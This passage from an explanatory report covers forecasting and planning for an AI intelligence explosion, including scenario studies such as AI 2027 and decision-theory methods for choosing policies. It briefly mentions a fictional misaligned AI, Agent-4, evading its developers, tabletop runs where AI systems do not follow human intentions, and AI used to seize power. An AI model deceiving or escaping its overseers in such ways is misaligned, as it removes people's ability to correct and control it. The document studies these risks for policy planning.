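| 30% | 39% | 56% |

On these assumptions, the chance of an explosion before the end of 2028 is between about 14% and 56%. The range is wide, but it rules out plans that treat the event as either negligible or certain. New evidence should also be able to lower the estimate. Suppose AECI growth returned to its earlier rate over the next two or three quarters, and the team judged that half as likely in a world heading for an explosion as in one that wasn't. A probability of 43% would then drop back to 27%. Writing down such judgements before the data arrive makes it harder to explain away an unwelcome result.

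## Writing scenarios: one storyline or several weighted futures

A probability helps planners decide how seriously to take an intelligence explosion, but it gives little idea of what officials would face during one or which options they would already have lost. Planners work that out with scenarios, which are written accounts of how the future might unfold.

Deterministic scenario planning means planning around one storyline as if it were certain to happen, while calibrated scenario planning means planning around several futures, with stated probabilities that planners check against events and revise. The two best-known examples in AI fall in between. *AI 2027* tells one detailed story, though its authors never claimed to be sure of it. The Centre for Future Generations, a think tank in Brussels, wrote five scenarios but chose not to give them probabilities.

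### The making of *AI 2027*

The researchers Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland, Thomas Larsen and Romeo Dean wrote the content of *AI 2027*, and the blogger Scott Alexander volunteered to rewrite it in a livelier style. According to the AI Futures Project's *About Us* page, they drew on more than a dozen tabletop exercises, in which people act out the roles of governments and AI companies, and hundreds of people reviewed the text. The researchers wrote the story one period at a time until they reached an ending, then scrapped it and started again. They later added a second, more hopeful ending, branching from roughly the same premises.

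The story follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, which is three to nine months ahead of its rivals. OpenBrain's AI systems speed up its algorithmic progress by 50% in early 2026 and triple its pace in January 2027. China steals the newest model a month later. During 2027, the systems go from doing most of a research engineer's job to outperforming people at every task.

AI 2027 presented its storyline as a best guess and called it highly uncertain. It treated the part up to the end of 2026 as better grounded, because that part mostly extended existing trends in compute, algorithms and test scores. After that, the storyline depends mainly on AI's effect on its own development. The paper described the pace in 2027 as roughly a median guess and said events could plausibly move up to five times slower or faster. At the slow end, the events set in 2027 would stretch to the end of 2031.

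The AI Futures Project also runs a tabletop exercise that starts at April 2027 in the story, the last point its writers considered close to a robust prediction. The AI systems follow human intentions in some runs and not in others, and a few runs have ended in a world war. The exercise therefore doesn't support planning around either of the written endings.

Many readers missed these qualifications. The AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* lists newspaper articles that implied the authors had been confident about 2027. When the scenario came out, Kokotajlo's median date for AGI was 2028 and Lifland's was 2031. Several articles compared the single most likely year from the old forecast with a median from a newer one, which exaggerated how much the authors had changed their minds.

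The most likely date and the median differ because a stage of development can take years longer than expected, but its length can't fall below zero. Suppose an explosion requires three independent stages, each with a 50% chance of taking three months, a 30% chance of taking six and a 20% chance of taking twelve. If every stage takes its most likely length, the story lasts nine months. But the chance of all three going that fast is only one in eight, and the median total is 18 months. A writer who keeps choosing the most likely next step can end up with a story that moves too fast, even though each step is reasonable.

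### Five futures from one method

The Centre for Future Generations published *The future of AI* in July 2025. Its scenarios differ mainly in whether automated research drives rapid progress and whether one dominant actor or several competing ones develop advanced AI. In Plateau, AI hits technical limits and settles into useful but narrow applications. In Big AI, a few companies dominate the market. In Diplomacy, a major incident slows development. In Arms Race, the US and China compete through state-backed projects. In Take-off, automated research leads to superintelligence.

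Each scenario has two endings. Plateau can lead to "a bright winter", in which investors lose money but cheap AI tools spread widely, or to "decentralised mayhem", in which people strip the safeguards from a powerful open model and use it for cyberattacks. The second ending is useful to planners because it describes serious harm from AI without an intelligence explosion, which a government that prepared only for an explosion could miss.

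To build its set of scenarios, the Centre for Future Generations listed 25 factors and kept nine, which it turned into yes-or-no questions. One asks whether AI agents can speed up the whole of AI research and development at least threefold. Another asks whether at least 20 countries and regions, including the US, the EU and China, have a binding agreement to restrict the most advanced models. The nine questions have 512 possible combinations of answers. The researchers removed combinations that they considered inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant, grouped the rest into about ten storylines, and revised them with 20 outside experts, excluding people with direct ties to industry.

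The result depended heavily on which combinations the researchers removed. They ruled out a US–China arms race without automated AI research, which alone eliminated 128 of the 512 combinations. They assumed that governments would not make AI a security priority without the rapid gains that automation brings. But two governments could each start a $10 billion programme years before automation arrives because they expect it, and that would meet the study's definition of an arms race.

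They also left out a scenario in which nobody misuses powerful open models on a large scale. They did not consider it unlikely, but misuse mattered more for policy. This is a sensible way to choose scenarios for discussion, but it means nobody can work out the odds of an event by counting the scenarios that contain it.

More questions make this problem harder. Convergence Analysis, a research group that works on AI scenarios, describes a study by Kilian and colleagues covering 14 factors, with over 15 million possible combinations. The researchers surveyed experts and used a computer to reduce these to four scenarios. This method can handle far more combinations than a team could sort by hand, but the scenarios are only as reliable as the experts' forecasts.

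The Centre for Future Generations included numerical estimates in its scenarios but gave no probabilities for them. Training compute initially grows 2.5-fold a year in Plateau and 3.5-fold in Take-off. The centre also estimated future scores on RE-Bench, METR's test of AI research tasks. The median forecast on Metaculus, a public forecasting site, was 1.21 by the end of 2025. That matched the Take-off estimate and was close to those for the other fast scenarios. A planner could have used this comparison to give the slower scenarios less weight, at least for the first year.

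In the Plateau scenario, progress has levelled off by late 2026 as data and investment run short. In autumn 2026, METR found that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, which is hard to fit into this scenario. Progress could still level off in 2027 or 2028, but describing that would take a scenario with a different beginning.

### What a single story is good for

Writing out what happens next exposes gaps that are easy to miss in an abstract proposal. The AI Futures Project's *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy* gives an example from a later scenario about what the US government should do. Its writers wanted the US and China to agree to pause before either had built a superhuman coder, but while writing they realised that a robust agreement would depend on verification technology that mostly did not exist. They added a crash programme to develop it, and changed their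 real policy priorities as well.

The same test can show that a policy does not address the main problem. In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain has an AI system it may not be able to control and a Chinese rival two months behind. Someone who proposes making developers legally liable for harm has to explain how the law would change OpenBrain's decision in that situation. Liability may still help with other dangers, but its supporters then have to specify which ones.

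Readers can also challenge a concrete story at a particular point. The commenter Wei Dai asked why the story's misaligned AI, Agent-4, does nothing when OpenBrain's staff catch it and cut off its shared memory. The AI Futures Project's *AI 2027: Media, Reactions, Criticism* reports that Kokotajlo thought this was a good objection. He suggested that Agent-4 might be excellent at AI research but poor at corporate politics, or that the staff might act before it found out. A government that planned to rely on catching such a system would need to know which explanation it was counting on.

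Dated claims also let people grade a story, as they did with this one's predicted benchmark scores. The authors invited bets, and Diego Basch staked $100 that AI would not reach their superhuman coder milestone by the end of 2028. But most of the bets people offered depended on whether an intelligence explosion would happen in 2027 or 2028. Although the story contains hundreds of details, much of whether it comes true depends on that one uncertainty.

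A good story also reaches people who would never read a table of probabilities. Almost a million people visited the website in the first few weeks. That reach helps anyone trying to get officials to think about an unfamiliar danger, but the uncertainty is easily lost, as it was in the newspaper reports.

### The arithmetic of detail

More detail makes a story easier to imagine but less likely to come true exactly as written. Psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman showed in 1982 that this can mislead professional forecasters. One group estimated the chance that the US and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations the following year. Another estimated the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and the two powers would then suspend relations. The second event can't be more likely than the first, since it is one way the first could happen. But the second group's average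 estimate was more than three times as high.

The AI Futures Project warns that its own method, writing a scenario, can make the writers overestimate how likely that scenario is, and that anchoring on it may be the biggest danger. A story also hides how confident its author is about each part, because a phrase like "with 38% probability" doesn't fit naturally into a narrative.

A story can be unlikely even when each of its steps is likely. If it has five independent steps, each with an 80% chance, the probability that all five happen is 0.8^5, or about 33%. With ten steps, it is about 11%.

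However, the steps in an AI scenario are rarely independent. A company that automates coding early will probably automate research early too, because the same improvements in its models help with both. The calculation should therefore use the chance of each step given that the earlier ones have happened. In the table, the first step has an 80% chance, and the conditional chance of the later steps varies.

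| Chance of each later step, given the earlier ones | All five steps happen | All ten steps happen |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 10% | Under 1% |
| 80% | 33% | 11% |
| 95% | 65% | 50% |
| 100% | 80% | 80% |

The figure is lower when success at one step provokes resistance to the next, as when automated coding alarms a government and it restricts further research, and higher when the steps share a cause. At the extreme, all ten steps together are as likely as any one of them, but a single mistake about the shared cause can then make all ten fail.

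The same arithmetic applies to events that a story leaves out. The writer Yitzi wrote an alternative to *AI 2027* in which a stock market crash, conflict over Taiwan and public protest delay the explosion into the next decade. The AI Futures Project replied that such shocks were one reason its median date was later than its most likely one. If three independent shocks each have a 30% chance, the chance that none happens is only 34%, even though a writer could reasonably leave out each one as unlikely. If a recession would cause the protests, the chance of avoiding all the shocks is higher, though it can't exceed 70%.

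An intelligence explosion is much more likely than the whole story, because it could happen without a Chinese theft or a company like OpenBrain. These calculations therefore don't show that an explosion is unlikely. A planner needs the probabilities of the few developments that would change a decision and can treat the rest of the story as illustration.

### The critics and the replies

The most detailed criticism of *AI 2027* concerned the computer model behind its dates. *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models* (titotal, 2025) focused on a curve for the length of tasks that AI systems can complete. The forecasters gave about a 40% probability to a version in which the first doubling in task length takes 4.5 months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before. At that rate, the curve reaches infinity after 45 months, whether it starts from tasks that take 15 minutes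 or 15 nanoseconds.

titotal, a computational physicist, also drew six curves that could each claim to fit the historical data if the author could explain away some of the points. They put superhuman coding anywhere from less than a year away to never. In titotal's view, the authors had chosen one narrow slice of the possibilities without showing that it was the right one.

The AI 2027 forecasters conceded some of titotal's criticisms. They told the AI Futures Project's readers that they had implemented the accelerating curve crudely, in a way that didn't suit arbitrary starting points, and that they relied more on a second model. Lifland paid titotal a $500 bounty and promised corrections, but he maintained that superhuman coders by 2027 were a serious possibility. *Analyzing a critique of the AI 2027 timeline forecasts* welcomed the challenge but found that titotal sometimes demanded too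 close a match with past data.

According to the AI Futures Project, Lifland then moved his median date for AGI from 2031 to 2033 in July 2025, partly because of corrections to the model. A two-year change is large for a government deciding when to start a programme, but it makes little difference to whether the government should have a plan. The two sides are closer on planning than their argument suggests. titotal recommended plans that are robust to extreme uncertainty, and the AI Futures Project wants policies that would work in many plausible worlds.

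Steve Newman objected to the forecast speed of the intelligence explosion. The forecast was that reaching full superintelligence would take about a century without AI's help and about a year with it, which Newman treated as roughly a 250-fold speed-up. A speed-up that large is possible only if the steps that stay at human speed make up less than 0.4% of the original work. Newman expected at least one bottleneck to prevent it.

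In a reply that the AI Futures Project endorsed, Ryan Greenblatt argued that an AI system better than the best human researchers would, by definition, have no research task left that only people could do. He agreed that compute might still be a bottleneck, but thought that much better research judgement could make the same compute over 100 times more useful. That estimate extends the gap between average and excellent researchers far beyond anything observed in people. Nobody has tested it yet, so a planner should allow both for compute limiting progress and for better judgement overcoming that limit.

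Other critics questioned the scenario's assumptions about conditions outside the company. Anton Leicht expected progress to slow as AI became more important, because companies would use more of their compute to serve customers and would face a public backlash. The authors answered that the explosion would take only about a year and happen mostly in private, and that private demonstrations would keep investors interested. Revenue growth in 2026 has made funding less of a worry, but serving more customers takes more compute.

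Max Harms expected several companies to race closely, without one pulling ahead, and to release their advanced models to the public. The authors replied that a lead of a few months would become a large gap in ability once progress sped up. To inspect one secretive leader, a regulator needs access to a single company, but in a close race it needs rules that bind all the competitors at once.

### Should scenarios carry probabilities?

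Scenario planning grew out of military research. In the 1950s, Herman Kahn and his colleagues at the RAND Corporation, a research institute that worked for the US Air Force, wrote scenarios about how a nuclear war might start and unfold. They had no record of such wars from which to calculate odds, and Kahn wanted officials to consider possibilities they preferred to avoid. RAND researchers also developed the Delphi method, in which experts give separate estimates and revise them after seeing the group's answers.

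The oil company Shell adopted scenarios around 1970. Pierre Wack's planning team described a future in which oil-producing countries restricted supply and prices soared, and the 1973 oil crisis made the team's work famous. Wack thought scenarios should change how managers saw the world. Planners in this tradition usually avoid probabilities, because managers who see them tend to prepare for the most likely future and forget the others. But the story of Shell's success comes largely from its own planners, and one well-timed warning is weak evidence that the method works in general.

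Climate scientists had the same argument in public after the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) published 40 emissions scenarios in 2000 without assigning them probabilities. The climatologist Stephen Schneider objected that policymakers needed some idea of the odds and would otherwise make up their own. Arnulf Grübler and Nebojsa Nakicenovic, who had worked on the scenarios, replied that human societies don't behave like repeatable experiments, so any probabilities would be subjective and could give a false impression of precision.

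The use of a later scenario, RCP8.5, supports Schneider's concern. Its developers chose it to represent the high end of emissions without climate policy, but many studies presented it as "business as usual". In 2020, Zeke Hausfather and Glen Peters pointed out that it assumed a fivefold increase in coal use by 2100 and asked researchers to stop treating it as the most likely outcome. Christopher Schwalm and colleagues defended it as a good match for total emissions up to the middle of the century. Both claims can be right, but a single label such as "business as usual" cannot convey that a scenario may be useful for the next 30 years and implausible for the end of the century.

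Official AI scenarios have mostly followed the approach of Shell and the IPCC. The UK Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) contains five futures: two in which progress slows, two in which it continues and one in which it takes off. The office left out likelihoods, arguing that more data or calculation can't resolve deep uncertainty. It also left out any new action by the UK government, so that departments could test policies against each future.

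Readers may assign their own odds when scenarios are published without any. A reader who treats the Government Office for Science's five futures as equally likely will give take-off a 20% chance, while one who gives equal weight to slowing, continuing and accelerating progress will give it 33%. The office never endorsed either number. It also uses probability words in its summary, where it writes that AI systems will "likely" work more autonomously by 2030.

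Stated probabilities warrant caution. Convergence Analysis cites a review of a 2019 forecasting tournament on AI in which the Metaculus community only narrowly beat chance. In another tournament, experts and superforecasters argued for months about the risks of AI, but their estimates did not converge. A forecast can also change what happens, because a government that believes an intelligence explosion is likely may act to prevent it.

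Convergence Analysis itself recognises that a strategy will usually work in some scenarios and fail in others, so planners still have to decide which group is more likely. A broad range such as 15–55% allows for disagreement but still rules out some decisions. Stating what the range assumes about government action partly answers the last objection, because a forecast of what happens without new policy does not become wrong when a new policy works.

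### A procedure for planners

Planners can start with a decision and ask which uncertainties would change it. A government deciding whether to fund the inspection system in the earlier example, which has a two-year lead time, would need to consider the speed of AI research and the number of companies near the frontier of AI development, but probably not the popularity of AI companions.

The next step is to write a few futures that do not overlap and together cover all the possibilities. They should include a plateau and a slow acceleration, because "explosion" and "nothing" leave out much of what could happen. The futures in the example below differ in how much progress leading companies make during 2027 and 2028, measured in years of progress at METR's baseline pace. At twice that pace, two calendar years would bring four years of progress.

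| Future | Years of progress in 2027–28 | Probability range | Signpost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plateau | Under 2 | 5–15% | Test scores rise more slowly than in the baseline period, even with more compute |
| Steady | 2 to 6 | 15–35% | Scores keep rising about twice as fast as in the baseline period |
| Slow acceleration | 6 to 12 | 20–45% | The pace keeps increasing but takes a year or more to double |
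| Explosion | Over 12 | 15–55% | The pace doubles within months, and the next doubling comes sooner |

The range for an explosion rounds the 14% to 56% calculated earlier, and the other ranges are only illustrative. All of them assume that no government deliberately slows AI development. A team should check that it can pick one number from each range so that they add up to exactly 100%. It should also check whether its decision changes within the ranges. For example, if the inspection system would be worth its cost at any probability of an explosion above 10%, arguing over whether the probability is 15% or 55% won't affect the decision.

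Each future then needs a story, perhaps two pages long, so that officials can find the gaps in their plans. The stories should be about equally long and vivid, since readers will tend to believe the one they can picture best. The team also needs signposts that show early on which future is unfolding. A doubling of the pace would fit both a slow acceleration and the start of an explosion, so the team also has to record how quickly the next doubling follows.

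A review date keeps the scenarios current. The Government Office for Science wrote its first AI scenarios in 2023, published them in April 2025 and replaced them in June 2026. That is too slow for scenarios that may diverge within months. A review every six months, and another after any major new measurement, would let a team revise its probabilities and rewrite any scenario whose opening events didn't happen. It would also catch an explosion that begins so late in 2028 that progress by the end of the year falls short of the last row.

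Several faults suggest that a set of scenarios is badly made:

- One future has the label "baseline" or "business as usual", with no stated probability to justify it.
- The middle scenario combines moderate versions of everything, so that readers can choose it without thinking about the others.
- Every scenario depends on the same untested assumption, such as a continued American lead.
- Things go well only in the scenario where governments adopt the authors' favourite policy.
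- The futures overlap, or their probabilities can't add up to 100%.
- The differences between scenarios would not change any decision.
- No observation in the next year could make one scenario less likely than another.

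## Choosing measures that hold up in fast and slow futures

After weighting the scenarios, a government still has to decide what to do. It could wait for clearer evidence, start preparing, or restrict AI research now. Each choice would turn out well in some futures and badly in others. Decision theorists have developed several methods for making such choices, which sometimes lead to different decisions.

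Suppose a government considers two futures, a fast one with an intelligence explosion and a slow one without. It scores each option by its combined harm and cost, and higher scores are worse.

| Option | Loss in the fast future | Loss in the slow future |
|---|---|---|
| Wait | 100 | 0 |
| Prepare | 40 | 5 |
| Restrict | 20 | 30 |

Preparing means paying for things like defences, inspectors and emergency plans, which would prevent more than half of the harm in the fast future. Restricting research would prevent more, but in the slow future the country would give up useful technology without gaining anything in return. All six numbers are invented, and real officials would probably find it harder to agree on real values than to do the calculations that follow.

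### Expected loss

The expected loss of an option is its average loss, weighted by probability. If p is the chance of the fast future, the three expected losses are:

- Wait: 100p
- Prepare: 40p + 5(1 − p) = 5 + 35p
- Restrict: 20p + 30(1 − p) = 30 − 10p

If the probability is 20%, the expected loss is 20 from waiting, 12 from preparing and 28 from restricting, so the government should prepare. Waiting is best only if the probability is below about 8%, and restricting only if it is above about 56%.

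John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern gave this method its modern foundation in *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior* (1944), for cases where people know the odds. Leonard Savage extended it to personal probabilities in *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954). He proved that anyone whose choices meet certain consistency conditions acts as if they assign a probability to every event and choose the option with the best average outcome.

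Preparing is the best option across the whole 15–55% range that the earlier scenario table gives for the chance of an explosion, so officials wouldn't have to agree on the odds. But at 55%, preparing beats restricting by only a quarter of a point, so a small change in the losses would reverse the result.

### Smallest maximum regret

Some people think nobody can put a meaningful probability on an intelligence explosion. Savage proposed a decision rule in 1951 that doesn't require one. For each possible future, the government compares the result of each option with the result of the best option for that future. The difference is the option's regret, and the government picks the option whose largest regret is smallest.

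In the fast future, restricting is best, with a loss of 20, and the regret is 80 for waiting and 20 for preparing. In the slow future, waiting is best, and the regret is 5 for preparing and 30 for restricting. Across both futures, waiting has a largest regret of 80, restricting 30 and preparing 20. The government should prepare, because that option has the smallest largest regret.

Because this rule ignores probability, it would give the same answer even if the chance of an explosion were one in a million. Adding an option that nobody would choose can also change which of the others wins, a problem the statistician Herman Chernoff pointed out in 1954. Suppose someone proposes a total ban on AI research, with a loss of 0 in the fast future and 80 in the slow one. The ban is a poor choice under this rule, since its largest regret is 80. But adding it raises the largest regret of preparing from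 20 to 40, while that of restricting stays at 30. Restricting now wins, although the losses from preparing and restricting are the same as before.

### Changing the losses

The original losses favoured preparing under both rules. Each row below changes one assumption.

| Assumption | Wait if p is below | Prepare if p is | Restrict if p is above | Smallest maximum regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original losses | 8% | 8–56% | 56% | Prepare (20) |
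| Preparation works badly: its fast loss is 70 | 14% | 14–33% | 33% | Restrict (30) |
| Preparation costs more: its slow loss is 15 | 20% | 20–43% | 43% | Prepare (20) |
| Restriction costs more: its slow loss is 60 | 8% | 8–73% | 73% | Prepare (20) |
| Rivals ignore the restriction: its fast loss is 60 | 8% | Above 8% | Never | Prepare (5) |
| All fast losses are ten times larger | 1% | 1–11% | 11% | Restrict (30) |

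The last row explains a common disagreement. One official may expect an explosion to bring economic turmoil and cyberattacks, while another thinks it could end in human extinction. Even if both put the probability of an explosion at 20%, they may want different policies, because the second puts the losses at least ten times higher. Better forecasts of AI progress wouldn't settle this disagreement.

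With the other numbers unchanged, preparing has the lowest expected loss at some probabilities of a fast future unless its loss in that future is about 87 or more. A loss that high would mean that preparing prevents hardly any of the harm. Under the regret rule, restricting becomes the best choice once preparing's loss in the fast future exceeds 50.

### Robust decision making

Real plans involve many more uncertainties than two futures and six losses. *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years* (Lempert, Popper and Bankes, 2003) sets out a method for such cases that they developed at the RAND Corporation. Lempert and Popper say they had been working separately on climate change and on eastern Europe's move from communism to market economies. Bankes, a computer scientist, was studying how to use imperfect models to prepare for the next war instead of the last one.

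The method, robust decision making, starts with a plan that people think will work in a wide range of futures. A computer runs the plan under many assumptions and finds the cases where it fails. Analysts look for what those cases have in common, and the planners change the plan and test it again. Lempert (2019), in *Robust Decision Making (RDM)*, compares this to a stress test and says the computing is meant to improve the decision, not the prediction.

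Suppose the government isn't sure how well preparing or restricting would work in the fast future. It tries losses of 20, 40, 60 and 80 for each, which makes 16 versions of that future. It decides that an option fails if its loss is more than 25 points higher than the best available option's.

Waiting fails in 15 of the 16 versions. Preparing fails in three and restricting in another three. But unlike preparing, restricting also fails in the slow future, where it does 30 points worse than waiting. Preparing fails only when defences work much less well than restrictions would have, so the government could draft restrictions now to use if the defences fall behind.

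These counts aren't probabilities, because the government picked the values to test. They also depend on what counts as failure. If the limit were 35 points instead of 25, restricting would pass in the slow future and the two options would tie.

*Making Good Decisions Without Predictions* (Lempert, Popper and colleagues, 2013) contrasts the method with planning around a single best estimate. The method's weakness is that it can vary only the assumptions that someone has put into the model. Researchers don't yet agree on how compute and labour combine in AI research, so a useful test for an intelligence explosion would have to include several rival models of the process. That would still be more informative than choosing one model and varying its numbers.

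### Adaptive plans

A government can adopt a policy now and revise it later. In 1974, the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher showed that avoiding an irreversible step has extra value when better information is expected. *Adaptive Policies, Policy Analysis, and Policy-Making* (2001), by Warren Walker, Adnan Rahman and Jonathan Cave, describes a procedure in which planners adopt a basic policy and decide in advance which signposts would lead them to change it, and how.

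*Shaping the Future* (Popper, Lempert and Bankes, 2005) gives the example of a "safety valve" in climate policy, which would ensure that emissions fell without letting the cost rise too far. This lets people who disagree about future costs support the same policy, because the policy will change if one side turns out to be wrong.

In the invented example, the government could prepare now and restrict research only if a warning sign appears. Suppose the sign appears in 80% of fast futures and 10% of slow ones. If the government switches in time, its loss in the fast future is 25, a little more than if it had restricted from the start. After a false alarm, it pays for both preparing and restricting, a loss of 35. Its average losses are then:

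- Fast future: 0.8 × 25 + 0.2 × 40 = 28
- Slow future: 0.1 × 35 + 0.9 × 5 = 8

This plan has a lower expected loss than any of the original options when the probability of an explosion is between 20% and 73%. Its largest regret, averaged over whether the sign appears, is 8, compared with 20 for preparing alone.

Most of that advantage depends on how well the sign distinguishes fast futures from slow ones. If it appears in only half of fast futures and in 30% of slow ones, the adaptive plan has the lowest expected loss only when the probability is about 55%. Lead time also matters. If restrictions take effect too late to reduce the harm, the plan is worse than simply preparing, because false alarms still cause losses.

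Christoph Winter and Charlie Bullock apply this reasoning to AI in LawAI's *Radical Optionality* (2026). Bullock (2026) presents it as an alternative both to leaving AI companies almost alone and to making them prove their systems are safe before developing them further. Governments would avoid heavy regulation for now while building the capacity to act later. The argument partly assumes that AI could transform society within ten years. In the example, someone who puts the chance of that below 8% should still wait.

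### The Institute for Progress's list

In August 2026, the Institute for Progress, a think tank in Washington, published 23 recommendations for US policy on automated AI research. It was responding to a letter in which more than 1,300 employees of AI companies asked the government to help develop ways of pacing AI research. The think tank found good evidence that automation was advancing quickly, but much less evidence of how far this would accelerate progress or what harm would follow. It therefore looked for "low-regret" measures, meaning ones worth taking despite this uncertainty. Fist, Khan and colleagues summarize them in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*.

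Each measure had to meet five criteria:

- It targets only AI development that could lead to serious and irreversible harm.
- It slows the spread of existing AI capabilities as little as possible.
- It has low costs or clear benefits even if automated research and its dangers prove unlikely.
- It does not put more cautious companies and countries at a systematic disadvantage.
- It does not create a regulatory system that someone is likely to misuse, for example to concentrate power in a few companies.

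Four of the criteria limit the cost or side effects of acting, and the other limits what a measure may target. None sets a minimum for how much a measure must reduce the harm from an explosion. In the invented example, a measure that costs very little in the slow future could meet all five and still barely reduce the loss of 100 in the fast one.

The third criterion also combines two kinds of measure. A strictly low-regret measure is worth its cost even if the feared future never arrives. Cheap insurance loses a little money in that case, as preparing does in the example. The list contains both kinds, as a sample shows.

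| Measure | Estimated cost | Use if progress stays slow | Limit if progress is fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early-warning system for new pathogens | $80 million a year | Detects natural outbreaks sooner | Does not supply masks or medicines |
| Larger federal AI testing centre | At least $84 million a year | Tests AI for cyber and biological dangers | Would need much more money and staff |
| Hardware for testing verification technology | Tens of millions of dollars | Lets companies check one another's safety promises | Most of the technology has no working prototype |
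| Highly secure data centre | $37–50 million for a proof of concept | Protects sensitive government systems | Protects only the models inside it |

The pathogen system is the clearest low-regret measure, since new diseases will appear whatever happens in AI. The testing hardware is closer to insurance. It would help build technology that lets one party check how another uses its AI chips without seeing confidential data. The Institute for Progress notes that, by some optimistic measures, barely 50 people worldwide work on such technology. It argues that without this technology, governments could enforce an international limit only with intrusive inspections or by shutting down data centres.

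Some recommendations mainly keep options open. One is for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the federal AI testing centre, to write guidelines for a period of extremely rapid progress. They would cover danger thresholds, human oversight and how to move researchers and computing power to safer work, but nobody would have to commit to following them. The Institute for Progress thinks they would be valuable mainly for making officials and companies plan for the "day after" an intelligence explosion begins.

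Other recommendations are much larger. The think tank wants tighter export controls on chips and chip-making equipment, faster approval of power lines, and special zones for data centres. It estimates that the US leads China by about eight months in AI capabilities, and that better policy could extend this lead to over two years in the best case. It argues that a longer lead would give American companies time to work on safety without falling behind.

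Sarma, Steratore and colleagues at RAND take a similar approach in *Recursive Self-Improvement and Automated AI Research and Development* (2026), proposing policy options that they expect to perform well across a range of possible paths for AI. Their report, published in October 2026, found that no AI company had disclosed a system that sets its own research agenda or designs its own successors. But AI systems already do enough research inside companies to have an insider's access to secret code, data and models. An attacker who took control of one could subtly influence how the company builds future systems. Better protection against this would be valuable in a slow future and even more so in a fast one, when AI systems would do more of the research.

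### Problems that cannot wait for better AI

If AI systems will soon be much better than people at solving problems, it might seem wasteful to work on most of those problems now, and a government could concentrate on making AI safe and leave the rest to the AI. William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse accept part of this argument in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025). For example, they see little point in spending more on drug discovery by human researchers if AI is about to transform it.

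They think it fails for problems that arrive before AI can help with them. For example, someone could use moderately advanced AI to seize control of a country or company. A more capable system might later know how to restore the balance of power, but whoever had seized control would also control that system.

Other problems arise later but can only be prevented early. Treaty negotiations are slow, and AI might not speed them up much. Elected officials serve terms of several years, so voters may choose who will govern during an intelligence explosion long before it starts. Early rules can also last. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect major new agreements on outer space by about 2027, and the last significant one has been in force for nearly 60 years.

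Some agreements are possible only while nobody knows who will win. The US and China might both prefer a guaranteed 20% of the world's power and resources to a 20% chance of controlling everything, and could promise in advance to share. Once one of them had won, it would have no reason to make that promise. Such a deal would also need a way to hold the winner to it, and nobody has found one yet.

Planners can sort measures by whether better AI could speed them up later. AI systems can already find faults in software, and better ones will do it faster. Some of that work can therefore wait, provided defenders get the better systems before attackers do. The Institute for Progress points out that biological defences depend more on factories, equipment and stockpiles. AI can't make up for a missing factory in a few weeks, so a government that wants one has to start early.

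MacAskill and Moorhouse also suggest ways to slow an explosion, such as mandatory safety tests, and, less obviously, starting it sooner. Faster progress on algorithms now would leave less room for improvement later, so the acceleration might be gentler. In the invented example, this would mean accepting a higher chance of a fast future in return for smaller losses in it. That trade is hard to justify because researchers don't have a good estimate of how much room for improvement remains.

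### Resilience without a forecast

Computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect AI to change society gradually, as electricity and the internet did. In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, they reject calculations based on the probability of an AI catastrophe because they see no record of similar events and no precise model from which to estimate it. Experts' personal estimates often differ by a factor of ten or more, and the effects of a policy are just as uncertain.

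"AI as Normal Technology" argues that governments should choose policies that remain helpful, or at least harmless, if the assumptions behind them turn out to be wrong. It also argues that a state should not restrict people's freedom because of contested beliefs that reasonable people can reject. It favours resilience, which means limiting the damage from shocks wherever they come from. This includes better cyber defences, early-warning systems, technical expertise in government and protection for whistleblowers.

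The argument is strong for those measures, but policymakers still need to do some forecasting, as Narayanan and Kapoor recognise. They sort resilience policies into four groups and describe three as "no regret". The fourth includes releasing models openly, encouraging competition and spreading authority among several regulators. These policies would help if AI develops gradually but could make a superintelligent system harder to control. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend pursuing them cautiously and being ready to change course.

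Suppose adding open model releases to the government's preparations cuts the loss in the slow future from 5 to 2 but raises the loss in the fast one from 40 to 60. Adding them lowers the expected loss only if the probability of an explosion is below 13%. Anyone who recommends such a policy is therefore assuming something about that probability, even if they don't state a number.

In May 2026, Kapoor and Narayanan argued in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* that restrictions on access to AI are brittle because they depend on a single barrier. They argued that if restrictions can gain a few months at most, governments should use the time to strengthen their defences. They pointed to software that finds security flaws automatically. It has outperformed people at some of this work for years, yet it is freely available and became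 a core tool for defenders.

That history is reassuring only if defenders have time to act. Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge that attackers briefly had the advantage when computer worms first spread across the internet, and that schools, hospitals and power grids are at real risk now. If AI made several such advances in a month, these organisations would have to adapt to all of them at once.

People who expect much faster change can still want many of the same measures. One critique, *AI Is Not Normal Technology*, suggests that Narayanan and Kapoor's policy conclusions may be correct because AI is not normal, since countries can't let their defences fall behind. Such agreement is useful evidence that a measure is robust, but weaker evidence that it is sufficient, because the two sides may support it for different purposes.

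### How low-regret measures can fail

Measures that suit every future may be too weak for the worst one. The Institute for Progress says AI's cyber capabilities are doubling about every five months and supports a three-year programme to find and repair flaws in widely used software. If that trend continued, capabilities would grow nearly 150-fold before the programme ended. An explosion would leave even less time. In the example, if preparing reduced the loss in the fast future only from 100 to 70, restricting would be better whenever the probability of that future was above 33%.

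Defenders of low-regret measures can reply that a modest programme is often the only way to get a stronger one. A government can't enforce a limit on AI research without inspectors and ways to measure what companies are doing. MacAskill and Moorhouse compare preparation to home insurance, which nobody can buy once the house is on fire. RAND's *Planning and Preparedness* also reports that the tools for a crisis have to exist before it begins. This reply works only if someone has the authority to use those tools and can do so in time, since draft rules are of little use if nobody may issue them.

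The losses from low-regret measures can also be larger than they seem. Suppose a measure loses 1 point in either future and prevents a loss of 10 in the fast one. It is worth adopting if the probability of an explosion is above 10%. But 23 such measures would lose 23 points in the slow future, not far below the 30 lost by restricting research. Their benefits would also overlap, since together they couldn't prevent a loss of more than the 100 points at stake. A government therefore has to judge the whole list as well as each item on it.

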